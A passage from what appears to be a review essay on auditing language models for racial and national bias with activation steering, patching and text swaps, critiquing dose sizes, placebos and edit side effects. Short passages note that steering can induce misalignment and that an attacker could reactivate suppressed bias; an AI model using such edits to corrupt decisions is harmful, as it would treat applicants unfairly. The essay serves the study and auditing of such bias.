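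The drop at the end is also only weak evidence of a safeguard. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim exclude the last layer from their measurements in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) because it is known to behave atypically. If Gemma were erasing the difference there, the two activations in a pair should become more alike, but their cosine similarity falls slightly.

### What a multiplier of 40 means

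Tripathy and Buckmann tested steering on 100 randomly chosen pairs. Gemma had approved 32 of the applications with white names and 31 of those with Black names. They added μ, multiplied by a factor from 5 to 40, to the activations of the 32 white-name approvals, one layer at a time. With a factor of 40, μ turned almost all of these approvals into denials at layers between 18 and 24. It had little effect in early and late layers.

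μ is the average change that a new name produces, so each multiplier gives the size of an edit relative to that change. The text swap produced a change of about 1μ at every layer and changed 22 of 1,500 decisions. The table below shows how much larger the edits were. Its last two columns assume that μ is 1 percent as long as the activation and at a right angle to it.

| Multiplier | Position along μ (white average 0, Black average 1) | Length of edit ÷ length of activation | Change in the activation's direction |
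|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (about the same as a new name) | 1 | 1% | 0.6° |
| 5 (smallest edit tested) | 5 | 5% | 2.9° |
| 10 | 10 | 10% | 5.7° |
| 40 | 40 | 40% | 21.8° |

Steering at 40 percent of an activation's length is strong but not unreasonable by the standards of steering research. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used the same relative strength as a good compromise between changing a model's behaviour and keeping it coherent. The multiplier needed to reach that strength is unusually large, however. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models towards behaviours such as flattery and refusal with multipliers of at most 2. The race vector needs more because changing a name barely alters the activation at the last token.

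An edit's relative length helps an auditor judge whether it is likely to damage the model. But to learn how Gemma would have treated an applicant of another race, the auditor needs a dose near 1. A dose of 40 moves a white-name application to the average position of the Black-name ones, then 39 times that distance further in the same direction.

### Dependence, fragility or damage

A reversal at this dose could mean that Gemma's decisions have a latent dependence on race, meaning that they would change if the group representation took values that a real change of name does not produce. Dependence in use, by contrast, means that a real change of cue alters the decisions. Suppose each unit of μ lowers the margin by 0.05. An application with a margin of 1.5 would fall to 1.45 after a change of name and stay approved, but at a dose of 40 it would fall to −0.5 and be denied. The name would then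 have a real effect, but it would change only the closest decisions.

Decisions may also be fragile, staying the same under small edits and changing suddenly under large ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated activations in Gemma-2-9B towards directions for gender and wealth. Small rotations had little effect on later layers, but the effect grew beyond a certain angle. Earlier, *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found regions in which a model's output hardly changes, separated by sharp boundaries. If Gemma's mortgage decisions work this way, dividing the effect of steering at strength 40 by 40 won't give the effect of a name.

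A third possibility is that a dose of 1 has a real effect but something else about the name cancels it. This is closest to the suppression that Tripathy and Buckmann have in mind. An auditor could test for it by leaving the white name in the file, adding μ once at layer 20 and measuring the margin. A clear drop would show that the text swap had hidden an effect. The researchers' smallest dose was 5, and they report reversed decisions instead of changes in the margin, so their results do not show which explanation is correct.

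Finally, the edit may have damaged the model's ability to assess mortgages. This seems to have happened to Llama-3.1-8B, which also treated the two sets of names equally in the text swap. In the layers where steering had an effect, the combined probability of A and B fell below one half, so the model would usually have answered with something else. Tripathy and Buckmann attribute this to the model's size and do not count it as resistance to steering. But Cyberey and colleagues steered the same model in credit decisions at much smaller doses and got usable answers, so the dose is at least as plausible a cause.

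Allowing only the answers A and B can hide such damage, because even a badly disrupted model must approve or deny. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) shows how quickly open-ended answers can deteriorate. Adding mean-difference vectors at 16 layers of a Qwen model left all answers coherent at a multiplier of 1, but only 20 percent at 3 and 1 percent at 5. The mortgage study reports no collapse in Gemma like the one in Llama.

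Gemma's results still warrant caution, because the edit that turned white-name approvals into denials left the white-name denials unchanged. At the highest dose, the model therefore denied almost everyone, whatever their credit score. This could mean that the model had become prejudiced or that it had fallen back on one answer. Checking whether the steered model's margins still rise with the applicant's credit score could distinguish these explanations.

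### Why the reverse edits did little

Tripathy and Buckmann ran three further tests, all of which reversed few decisions. They conclude that Gemma's hidden bias is asymmetric, since pushing white-name applications towards the Black average changes decisions and pushing the other way does not. But the four tests are not mirror images of one another. Suppose that adding μ lowers the margin and subtracting it raises the margin by the same amount:

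| Application | Edit | Reversal counted | Expected effect on the margin | Reported reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White name, approved | Towards Black | To denial | Closer to zero, then below it | Nearly all |
| Black name, approved | Towards white | To denial | Further above zero | Few |
| White name, denied | Towards Black | To approval | Further below zero | Few |
| Black name, denied | Towards white | To approval | Closer to zero | Few |

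The middle two rows should show few reversals even if the effect of μ is perfectly symmetric, because the edit reinforces the existing decision. Only the first and last rows are comparable, and distance from the approval threshold could explain the difference between them. Gemma denied more than two-thirds of the applications, including some with very poor credit scores. If an edit moves every margin by 3 toward the opposite decision, an approval at 2 becomes a denial at −1, but a denial at −5 rises only to −2 and remains a denial.

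The draft also describes the second row inconsistently. Its list of tests has Black-name approvals pushed towards white, but its account of the results has Black-name denials. If the list is right, this test is useful evidence against general damage, because an edit of the same length in the opposite direction would have left the approvals unchanged. A large push would then not be enough by itself to produce denials.

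Qwen2.5-14B also decided fairly in the text swap but showed the opposite asymmetry: steering mostly reversed decisions about applicants with Black names. If these were approvals that became denials, pushing an application towards the white average lowered its chances, which is hard to see as hidden prejudice against Black applicants. When names have almost no effect on decisions, the remaining difference between the group averages could point towards approval in one model and denial in another for incidental reasons, and a multiplier of 40 magnifies it in both cases.

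Steering can also be asymmetric for attributes other than race. When *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) steered a model's prose between calm and storm, calm passages turned stormy more easily than stormy ones turned calm. The layer pattern in the mortgage study also appears with other attributes. Raj found that steering for behaviours unrelated to race worked best in the middle layers of two Llama models and a Mistral model, and in later layers of Qwen2.5-7B. Gemma and Qwen differed in the same way in the mortgage study, so the insensitivity of Gemma's late layers is weak evidence that the model has learned to ignore race there. The answer may already be determined by that point.

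The fixed answer letters could also have contributed. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) computed steering vectors for whether behaviour was taboo, normal or expected, with one letter for each answer. When they reassigned the letters, steering pushed the models more towards the old letter than towards the old meaning. In the mortgage study, B always meant denial. If Black names made Gemma very slightly more likely to choose the letter B itself, μ would include that effect, and a multiplier of 40 would enlarge it. Gao, Peng and colleagues found the problem mainly in later layers, so it is more of a concern for Qwen than for Gemma's middle layers. An auditor could rule it out by making A mean denial in half of the prompts.

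### Late vectors in a middle layer

Steering had little effect in Gemma's late layers, so Tripathy and Buckmann tested whether the race difference in those layers was still relevant to decisions or just noise. They took the race vectors from layers 40 to 46 and added them at layer 24. The vector from layer 46 reversed every white-name approval at a multiplier of only 10, and the vectors from layers 44 and 46 reversed more approvals than layer 24's own vector did. The researchers conclude that the later layers amplify a signal that affects decisions.

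However, the comparison used equal multipliers even though the vectors differ in length. The late vector is about 1,200 long, while the vector at layer 24 has only begun to grow. If the layer 24 vector were 300 long, for example, multiplying it by 40 would give an edit of length 12,000, the same as multiplying the late vector by 10. The late vector would then reach the same result with a smaller multiplier because it was four times as long.

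The multiplier also stops corresponding to the text swap when a vector moves between layers. One unit of the late vector equals the shift that a name change produces at layer 46, but in this example it is already a dose of 4 at layer 24, where the largest edit would be longer than the activation itself. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids this by expressing every edit as a fraction of the length of the activation it changes.

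The experiment suggests that the late difference is more than noise, because there is no particular reason to expect a random vector to push decisions towards denial. Showing that the signal gets stronger in later layers would require rescaling all the vectors to the same length before adding them at layer 24.

### Matching a placebo for size

The same issue affects their placebo edit, which used vectors from pairs of same-race names. These vectors reversed far fewer approvals than μ did. The researchers infer that differences between names in general cannot explain the reversals, but the placebo vectors were also much shorter than μ.

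The shortness of these vectors shows that Gemma represents the two groups of names as systematically different. In pairs from the same race, the individual differences have no common direction, so they largely cancel. As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out, two equally long vectors in opposite directions average to zero.

But this also makes the steering comparison unfair. The researchers do not report rescaling the placebo. If it was a fifth as long as μ, multiplying it by 40 gave an edit only as long as 8 times μ. A shorter edit should reverse fewer decisions whatever its direction, so the placebo cannot show that the reversals were due to race.

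Large edits in arbitrary directions sometimes change behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction moved the measured behaviour by 7 to 8 percentage points at the two highest strengths, although the intended direction moved it much further. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that some models drifted noticeably towards English under random edits. But Raj found that learned vectors increased the target behaviour by 12 points on average, while random vectors of equal length had almost no effect. μ might well, therefore, still have a larger effect than a random vector of the same length.

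A placebo vector of the same length as the real one may not be a fair comparison. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) explain that two vectors of equal length can disrupt a model to very different degrees, so they adjusted each edit until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. They also tested two kinds of placebo against a vector that made a model less prone to flattery. None of 320 random directions matched the vector's effect. Of 320 vectors made from the same examples as the real one but with randomly reversed labels, four exceeded its effect, but all four pointed in nearly the same direction as the real vector, so they had kept part of what a placebo is meant to leave out.

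Tripathy and Buckmann's placebo, which uses same-race names, avoids that problem better than shuffled labels would, since no pair contrasts the two races. Rescaling it would take little work. But even if μ outperformed the rescaled placebo, that would not prove that the vector represents race alone, since the names may also suggest class. The researchers also searched for individual features with sparse autoencoders and found none that clearly represented race. They suggest that the information may be spread over many features or that their autoencoders were too small.

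### When latent dependence matters

Tripathy and Buckmann argue that latent dependence matters for safety even if it never affects an ordinary application. A developer who trains a model to be fair may suppress its racial associations without removing them, and a later change or a deliberate attack could reactivate them. An audit of the model's answers would not detect the suppressed associations. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues similarly argue that when a model refuses questions about social groups, auditors may count the refusal as fairness although the model still encodes unfair preferences. Tripathy and Buckmann also induced racial bias in Gemma by other means.

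This is a reasonable argument about security, since a bank that relies on a model should care how easily someone could corrupt it. But any model that can distinguish Black names from white ones could in principle be made to treat them differently, so the possibility alone does not show that the model is already prejudiced. The evidence would be stronger if racial bias were easier to induce than an equally arbitrary bias, such as one against applicants from a particular county. The researchers also propose that vendors show that such vectors do not alter decisions, but this test would need a limit on how strongly the vectors are applied.

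For an applicant today, whether the model depends on group membership in actual use matters more, and changing a different cue in the text may reveal this dependence when changing names does not. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large minority populations. They replaced each neighbourhood's minority share and relative income with those of a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. Llama-3.1-8B, which had treated the two sets of names equally, denied the original versions more often in all 15 combinations of state and group. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it denied 54.7 percent of the original versions and 34.0 percent of the edited ones.

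The prompts and applications differ from those in the name study, and a neighbourhood's minority share is not an applicant's race, but the comparison shows that equal treatment of names does not guarantee that a model's mortgage decisions are independent of race. An audit that measures only denial rates can also miss a difference in treatment. Mistral-7B denied the two versions at nearly equal rates, but when it denied both, it gave significantly more reasons for the minority-neighbourhood version in 12 of the 15 combinations. Real applicants would have to address those reasons before applying again.

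## National, political and religious identity

Researchers have edited the internal representations of race and gender in several models, but they have mostly tested nationality by swapping words in the text. A country's name is easy to swap and less ambiguous than a first name. However, swapping it also changes the associated facts about law, military power and alliances, some of which may properly affect the answer.

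### Exchanging two countries

In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models, half from US developers and half from Chinese ones, for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's. Each request gave the nationality of the person it would affect. The user's country appeared only in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. The researchers then swapped the two countries and recorded whether the model refused.

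When they exchanged countries on the US side with countries on the China side, average refusal rates changed by at most 1.7 percentage points. Effects in opposite directions can cancel in an average, so they also looked only at the requests whose answer changed:

direction of disagreement = (b − c) / (b + c)

Here b is the number of requests that the exchange turned into refusals, and c is the number it turned into acceptances. If b is 30 and c is 20, the score is 10/50, or 0.2, even though the refusal rate for 576 requests changes by only 1.7 points. Chance alone also produces scores above zero. With ten changed answers, for example, the score would average about 0.25, ignoring its sign. After subtracting the score expected by chance, the researchers found a bias of 0.14 between the US and China sides. For pairs of neutral countries, the bias was −0.004, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.04,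 so exchanging countries does not by itself create a bias on this measure.

The models tended to refuse requests targeting the US side less often. When the user asked only for someone else to lose power, the odds of a refusal were 17 percent lower if a user on the China side targeted the US side than if a user on the US side targeted the China side. This pattern did not detectably differ by the developer's country.

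An exchange puts each country in both roles, so it cannot detect an effect that is the same in both. If mentioning China raised the refusal rate by 3 points whether the Chinese person was the user or the target, the rate would rise by 3 points for both versions of a request and the difference between them would be zero. Martorell and colleagues found a similar pattern when they estimated the two roles separately. Models refused more often if either person came from China or one of its allies, even on the control requests, which shifted no power and had shown no bias in the exchange.

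Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, asked models which of two countries acted more justifiably in scenarios such as one country shooting down a military aircraft that had entered its airspace. The scenarios covered 28 country pairs. They tested seven models, comparing the base version of each, which had only learned to predict text, with the chat version that the developer trained further. They also asked which country acted less justifiably. A model with a real preference should switch countries between the two questions, so the main analysis used only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the answer usually switched.

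On a log-odds scale where zero means no preference, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 on favouring China. The chat version scored +2.91, which means it favoured China by about 18 to 1. The training that turns the base version into the chat version moved six of the seven model families in the direction expected from the developer's home country. But GLM's base version already behaved unlike the others, and Mistral's chat version put only 9 percent of its probability on the two permitted answers in English. Without these two families, four of five moved as expected, and only Qwen ended with a clear preference for China.

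The study is good evidence that further training changed Qwen's answers. Its title is stronger than this evidence supports, because further training also uses data and because, as Bladon and Bent acknowledge, the base models may have preferences that a forced choice does not bring out.

### The effect of any change in wording

Longer answers can also differ for reasons unrelated to the countries. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models scenarios in which one country violates international law against another, then swapped the aggressor and target. The models classified the act, rated its severity or argued for one side. Another language model scored each pair of answers from 0 to 15 for how unequally they treated the two countries. As a baseline, the study kept the countries in place and reworded only the first line of the prompt.

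| Countries in the scenario | First line reworded | Countries exchanged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In conflict or political tension | 2.54 | 3.78 | 1.24 |
| Fictional, or without recent conflict | 2.25 | 2.82 | 0.57 |

Rewording a line that contained no information about the countries produced a score two-thirds as large as the 3.78 for countries in conflict. An auditor who reported 3.78 without this baseline would greatly overstate the political bias. Beyond the baseline, the effect of swapping countries was still about twice as large for countries in conflict or tension as for the controls.

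The same problem arises with the user's nationality. The researchers began some prompts with a line such as "I'm a law student", with or without a country. Changing the student's country from the aggressor to the target altered the answers by 2.06 to 4.22 points, depending on the model. Adding either country to a line that named none altered them by 2.21 to 4.00. On a scale from −1 to 1, the net shift towards the user's own country was 0.03 to 0.12, and it was statistically significant in one model. Most of the change therefore did not favour the user's country, and much of it may have been ordinary sensitivity to wording.

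### Facts that come with a country

Some differences between countries justify different answers. If the question is whether the International Criminal Court can try a soldier, it matters that Japan has joined the court and China has not. Whether an attack would draw in other countries depends on alliances, and whether a threat is credible depends on military strength. A person's nationality can determine whether they may work in a country or whether sanctions apply to them. As with department choice in the Berkeley admissions example, the auditor has to decide which of these influences on the decision are acceptable.

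Facts can also make one version of a scenario less plausible. In 22.3 percent of the scenarios involving conflict or tension, Qwen3.5-122B disputed the premise for only one of the two countries. In a published example, a larger Qwen model directly analyzed the legality of a bombing by Saudi Arabia, but when the same bombing was attributed to Yemen, it corrected the user about who Yemen's armed forces are. Abboud and colleagues call this the accuracy channel. When they told Qwen3.5-122B to accept the stated facts, its score for unequal treatment fell by 1.08 points. They still consider the disparity a problem because the user who asks about Yemen gets a different answer, but the remedy would be to train models to accept hypothetical cases rather than to make them more favorable to Yemen.

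Countries are even harder to swap in accounts of real historical events. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, made such swaps and found that models sometimes detected the inconsistency.

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, avoided much of this problem by writing sentences with enough evidence to determine the correct label. If a country's funding claims collapse when its partners ask for verification, the label should be "Not Credible", whether the country is Sweden or Algeria. The 16 models they tested still favoured Western and wealthier countries. Further training reduced bias in their data, which seems to contradict Bladon and Bent, but the different tasks may explain this. Such training could make a model better at following the evidence in a sentence while also giving it a preference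 when the evidence is inconclusive.

### Readable, faithfully arranged and used

None of these experiments shows how a model represents a country or any other identity. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) examined Mistral-7B's internal representations of political, religious and racial identity as the model predicted how Americans in groups such as Asian Hindus or young Democrats answer survey questions.

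Robbani distinguishes three properties of a model's information about groups. The information is readable if a simple formula can recover it from the activations. It is faithfully arranged if groups with similar real-world opinions lie close together inside the model. It is used if changing it changes the model's answers.

Robbani used rank correlation to compare the distances between groups in the model's activations with the distances between the groups' real survey answers. If the survey distances between groups A and B, B and C, and A and C are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, and the internal distances are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09, the rank correlation is 1 because both sets have the same order. For groups defined by age and party, the best attention heads reached about 0.6 after a correction for choosing the best of many. One head in layer 11, L11 H16, matched the survey distances to some degree for all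 six combinations of attributes that Robbani tested.

The model's answers barely depended on the identity in the prompt. Robbani measured how much closer a prediction came to group B's real answers when the prompt described B instead of A:

gain = distance(prediction for A, real answers of B) − distance(prediction for B, real answers of B)

The average gain was about 0.004, compared with a total prediction error of about 0.37, so replacing the whole identity moved the predictions by less than 2 percent of their error. A second estimate, from other questions, was 3.2 percent, ranging from 1.0 percent for groups defined by education and income to 9.2 percent for race and political ideology.

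Patching an identity should not normally move the answers further than changing it in the prompt, so the effect of this text swap is an upper limit for the effect of the internal edit. Robbani patched all 32 heads of layer 11 at the position where the prompt stated the identity. The test used 12 pairs of groups for each combination and 20 questions on which each pair disagreed strongly.

| Groups defined by | Match with real arrangement | Gain from changing the prompt | p-value of the patch |
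|---|---|---|---|
| Race and ideology | 0.30 | 0.0176 | 0.002 |
| Age and party | 0.63 | 0.0165 | 0.022 |
| Race and party | 0.52 | 0.0032 | 0.11 |
| Religion and party | 0.52 | 0.0020 | 0.15 |
| Education and income | 0.58 | 0.0194 | 0.23 |
| Race and religion | 0.21 | 0.0026 | 0.27 |

Only the result for race and ideology passed a correction for multiple tests. In that case, the patch recovered 42 percent of the gain from changing the prompt, a shift of only about 0.007. Percentages are unstable when the gain from changing the prompt is this small. For religion and party, the patch's shift was 170 percent of that gain but was not distinguishable from zero. Because each group combines two attributes, the experiment cannot establish whether race contributed to the effect for race and ideology.

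A faithful arrangement did not predict whether the model used it. The patch worked most clearly for race and ideology, where the arrangement was among the least faithful, and had no clear effect for education and income, where it was among the most faithful. Six combinations are too few to estimate a general relationship, but they show that an auditor cannot infer one property from the other. Robbani also measured the arrangement in prompts without a survey question. Adding a question lowered the match for education and income from 0.67 to 0.10, so part of the structure was missing when the model had to answer. Each patch also covered only one layer, so it could miss an identity that the model stores in several layers.

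Patching head L11 H16 alone for race and religion moved the predictions away from the target group's real answers, and did worse than patching a random head in all 12 pairs. General damage is an unlikely cause, because when Robbani shuffled the numbers in the patched activation, the answers moved twice as far but in no consistent direction. The original shift was tiny (0.0005), and the head's arrangement was weaker for race and religion than for the other combinations. An auditor who chose this head because its arrangement looked faithful could still have concluded that the model treats a religious group in the opposite way to how it really does.

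Other studies also find that models represent information they hardly use. In *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), patching the attention output at one layer clearly moved an internal readout towards another language, but it switched the model's answer to the one for that language in only 1 of 80 pairs. Patching the residual stream at the same layer switched the answer in 29 of the 80.

Whether a model uses its knowledge of a country can also depend on the rest of the prompt. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) asked models for advice about social customs in 75 countries, then added a false statement about the local custom. After that, Llama-3.1-8B kept to the true custom on only 25.5 percent of the questions it had answered correctly from the country alone. The figure rose to 88.9 percent when the researchers blocked the false statement inside the model, so the knowledge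 of the country had still been available.

Robbani did not test nationality, which may matter more than the identities in that study. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) found that the country label accounted for almost all the improvement from giving a model a European survey respondent's profile. Giving the model the wrong country name made its answers less like those of the respondent's own country, but not clearly more like those of the country named. Swapping the country name in the text can therefore remove the effect of the original nationality without producing the effect of the new one.

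### Whose identity?

A prompt can involve several people. If a bank employee asks a model to assess Lakisha Washington's loan file, the employee is the user and Washington is the subject. Counterfactual fairness in lending concerns the subject's group. If the answer changes with the employee's nationality, the model may be treating users unfairly or flattering them, which is a separate issue from fairness to the subject. The identities in Robbani's study belonged to a third kind of person, a survey respondent whom the model was imitating.

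*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) studies partisan identity in Llama 3.1 8B. Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to learn a direction that separates Republican from Democratic text. At layer 18, this direction ranked a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one 94.5 percent of the time. The difference in means, the usual way to compute a direction, did so only 71.5 percent of the time, which suggests that it misses much of the partisan signal.

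Tam then steered the model while it completed 150 prompts. When steered left, it continued "Medicare for All would" with praise for a fairer health system. When steered right, it predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed an invented quotation to a Republican congressman. Steering also changed the answers to some prompts without explicit political content, such as where to move in the US, but not advice about which car to buy. Removing the direction did not reliably produce neutral text. For example, the completion about Medicare for All remained conservative.

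Tam concludes that the model tailors its answers to the user's inferred party. However, the party labels described the people who wrote the tweets, and the steered model was writing its own text. The direction may only control whether the model writes like a Republican or a Democrat, without representing anything about the user. Tam set the edits at 15 to 30 percent of the activation's length, so the problem with edit size in the mortgage study applies here too. A better test would match the size of the edit to the shift that occurs when the user is described as a Republican or a Democrat.

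Editing every token position can change how the model represents both the user and the subject, which makes the two roles harder to separate. PowerBench states their nationalities in different parts of the prompt, so an auditor could edit one and leave the other unchanged.

### What a nationality swap would require

We found no experiment that swaps a person's nationality inside a model and measures the effect on a judgment about that person. The closest experiments edit representations of countries for other purposes. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) edited country-related components in Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model. One editing method changed the model's answer about a capital city from Ottawa to Canberra, but another left it at Ottawa. *Geometric Representations of African Languages* (2026) added country directions to the residual stream and checked whether the resulting text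 seemed to come from the intended country. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) built a vector for each country from prompts that contrast people with opposite values, so the vectors may represent those values more than nationality.

An auditor could test fairness with loan files that state everything relevant to the decision, including the applicant's income, debts and right to remain in the country. Each file would have two versions that differ only in whether the applicant is Brazilian or Norwegian. To learn the directions for nationality, she would use other texts and match the people in them for occupation and income, because models associate nationality with class. In *Analysing LLM Persona Generation and Fairness Interpretation in Polarised Geopolitical Contexts*, Aizaz and Nguyen (2026) asked five models to invent Palestinian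 and Israeli people. The Israelis were almost always middle class, while the Palestinians were divided between lower and middle class.

The texts should also mention both countries in other roles, such as a holiday destination or an export market. Otherwise, the direction may represent the topic of Brazil instead of a person's Brazilian nationality.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) offers a suitable form for the edit, which removes one concept's direction and adds another's:

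h′ = h − (h·u₁)u₁ + βu₂

Here u₁ would be the Brazilian direction and u₂ the Norwegian one. The auditor would measure β, the size of the addition, on the Norwegian version of the same file instead of choosing it by looking at the loan decisions. The two directions may overlap, so she should compare the edited activation's projections onto both with the Norwegian file's.

Neutralising nationality would be a poor substitute for this swap. Arif and colleagues found that naming the United States changed the activations less than naming any other country. A model given no country behaves much as if the country were the United States, so removing the applicant's nationality might lead the model to treat the applicant as American.

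The auditor would edit only the positions that concern the applicant, then ask the model questions about the file:

| Question after a swap from Brazilian to Norwegian | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| What is the applicant's nationality? | Norwegian |
| Does the applicant need a permit to work in Sweden? | No longer needs one |
| What is the loan officer's nationality? | Unchanged |
| What are the applicant's income and religion? | Unchanged |
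| Which country does the applicant's employer export to? | Unchanged, even if it is Brazil |

The work permit question tests whether the model uses the new nationality when reasoning about law, as it should. The religion question tests whether the model infers a person's religion from their country, an association that should not affect the loan.

As controls, the auditor would add a random direction of the same size and swap the activations of two Brazilian applicants with similar files. She would also swap two nationalities for which text swaps had found no difference, and reword an irrelevant line to measure how much the loan score varies anyway. To separate the effect of the user's nationality from that of the subject's, she would repeat the test with the edit applied to the loan officer. If changing the officer's nationality moved the decision as much as changing the applicant's, this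 would show that the model responds to a country in the prompt, but not that it treats Brazilian applicants unfairly.

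## When an edit changes more than the group

Asking an edited model about an applicant's income or religion can show that a nationality edit has changed something besides nationality. It is easiest to see why edits do this, and why they can also miss part of what they target, in a model small enough to work out by hand.

### Race and prestige on two axes

Suppose a model places every loan applicant on two axes, one for race and one for the prestige of the applicant's background. In the texts an auditor uses to find the race direction, the average white applicant is at (1, 0.3) and the average Black applicant is at (−1, −0.3). The means differ by 2 on the race axis and by 0.6 on the prestige axis. The model's credit score is the prestige value, so the race value has no effect on it.

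The difference in means is d = (2, 0.6). If the auditor subtracts d from a white applicant's activation, the score falls by 0.6, and she reports a racial bias that the model does not have. A swap does little better, even between two applicants with the same prestige. If the target is at (1, p) and the source at (−1, p), replacing the target's projection onto d with the source's moves the activation by

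−(4 / 4.36) × (2, 0.6) = (−1.83, −0.55)

The prestige value drops by 0.55 although the two applicants did not differ in prestige. The edit moves along a slanted line, so it changes prestige whenever it changes race.

The opposite error can occur only if the model has a second representation of race. Suppose the auditor's texts state race outright, but the model has another race axis that responds only to hints such as a college or a dialect. Hu and colleagues found something similar, in that stated race and hints activated partly different neurons. The auditor's texts don't vary along the second axis, so d has no component along it. Real Black and white applicants differ by 1 on this axis, and the next table shows what happens if the score depends on it.

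| The score equals | Effect of changing race on both race axes | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Prestige | 0 | 0.6 |
| Half the second race axis | 0.5 | 0 |
| Prestige plus half the second race axis | 0.5 | 0.6 |

In the last row, the 0.6 comes entirely from prestige and includes none of the racial effect. This row is the most misleading because even an auditor who knew the true effect was 0.5 would take 0.6 for a slightly noisy measurement of it.

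A text swap may not expose either error. If changing the name also shifts prestige by 0.6, both methods give 0.6 in the first row, and their agreement shows only that they share a confound.

An edit may also activate components that the model was not using before. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* cites a 2023 finding by McGrath and colleagues that some components stay inactive until a researcher disables another component, and then perform its function. Neutralising race in one part of the model could therefore leave a decision unchanged even if the decision had depended on that part.

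### How neutralising can create a bias

Neutralising has a worse problem in the two-axis model, where it can give different scores to applicants who had the same score before the edit. For example, a white applicant at (1, 0.2) and a Black applicant at (−1, 0.2) both start with a score of 0.2. After the auditor projects out d, the white applicant's score is −0.09 and the Black applicant's is 0.46.

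An auditor who compares only the group averages would miss the damage. The averages were 0.3 and −0.3 before the edit and are both 0 after it, so the auditor would see a gap of 0.6 disappear and conclude that the edit had removed a bias.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, describe the same geometry with profession and gender in place of prestige and race. They studied methods that train a classifier to detect gender in the activations and then project out the direction the classifier uses. They prove that the classifier may use profession even when gender features alone allow perfect accuracy. Classifiers of this kind favour the widest margin between the two groups, and if profession helps to separate the cases closest to the boundary, tilting the direction towards profession widens the margin.

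The experiments covered three language tasks and one synthetic task. As the correlation between the unwanted concept and the main task rose, the removal method destroyed more of the information the main task needed, until the classifier was guessing at random. Applying the method to a classifier that did not use the concept made the classifier either start using it or become less accurate. A change in a model's answers after removal is therefore poor evidence that the model had relied on the concept the researcher meant to remove.

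These results are from older and smaller models, and they concern removal. Two years later, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared removal with edits that replace one value of a property with another. They used two measures. Completeness is how fully an edit changes the property it targets, and selectivity is how little it changes a property it doesn't target:

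completeness = 1 − distance(target property after the edit, intended value)

selectivity = 1 − distance(other property before, other property after) / m

Separate classifiers, trained on data not used for the edit, estimate the probability of each value. The distance is the total variation distance between two sets of probabilities, and m is its largest possible value. For example, if the race classifier assigns a 90 percent probability to "white" after a swap to "white", completeness is 0.9. If the probability that the applicant is working class moves from 50 to 30 percent, the distance is 0.2 and m is 0.5, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. Canby and colleagues combine completeness and selectivity in a harmonic mean, here 0.72, so that an edit that does nothing cannot score well just because it is perfectly selective.

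They tested six methods on BERT, a language model from 2018, using sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject. The target was the subject's grammatical number (singular or plural), and the other property was the number of the noun just before the verb. Every method traded one measure against the other, and none was reliable at all layers. At every layer, methods that replaced the value were more complete and more reliable than methods that removed it. This favours swapping race over neutralising it, though results on grammar in BERT may not carry over to credit decisions.

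An auditor could apply the same check to race, class and age, but classifiers show only what information can be read from the activations, not which information the model uses to decide. The classifiers must also be trained on balanced data. Canby and colleagues selected examples in which the two properties were independent, because otherwise a classifier for one could have relied on the other, as Kumar and colleagues warned.

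### Side effects in larger models

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested the side effects of steering 29 features in a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The features, found with a sparse autoencoder, related to social bias and political views. At moderate steering strengths, the model kept most of its general knowledge. But steering a feature that responded to discussions of gender bias raised the gender bias score by 10 percent and the age bias score by 13 percent. Steering a feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percent, while steering the feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9 percent.

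The researchers had chosen the features by the texts that activated them, but strengthening a feature does not necessarily change behaviour on the same subject. The measurements are noisy because they rest on ten sampled answers per question. In a small comparison, ordinary prompts had side effects of about the same size, so the problem is not unique to internal edits.

Later studies, including *SteeringControl* and *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), test side effects more systematically. The latter evaluates steering methods on up to 500 concepts for fluency, relevance, knowledge, truthfulness and social bias. For each concept, it uses 20 questions per bias score and records the score's absolute value. With so few questions, chance alone would push the absolute value above zero, so an auditor would have to compare the edited model with the unedited one on the same questions.

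According to *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026), even when a direction separates two groups very well, steering with it may produce the opposite of the intended behaviour. This is another possible reason why steering and stated race gave opposite results in Cyberey and colleagues' trial task. A simple check would be to ask the steered model for the defendant's race.

### Pathways that only the edit opens

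An edit can also produce exactly the expected answer by a route that the model never uses. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

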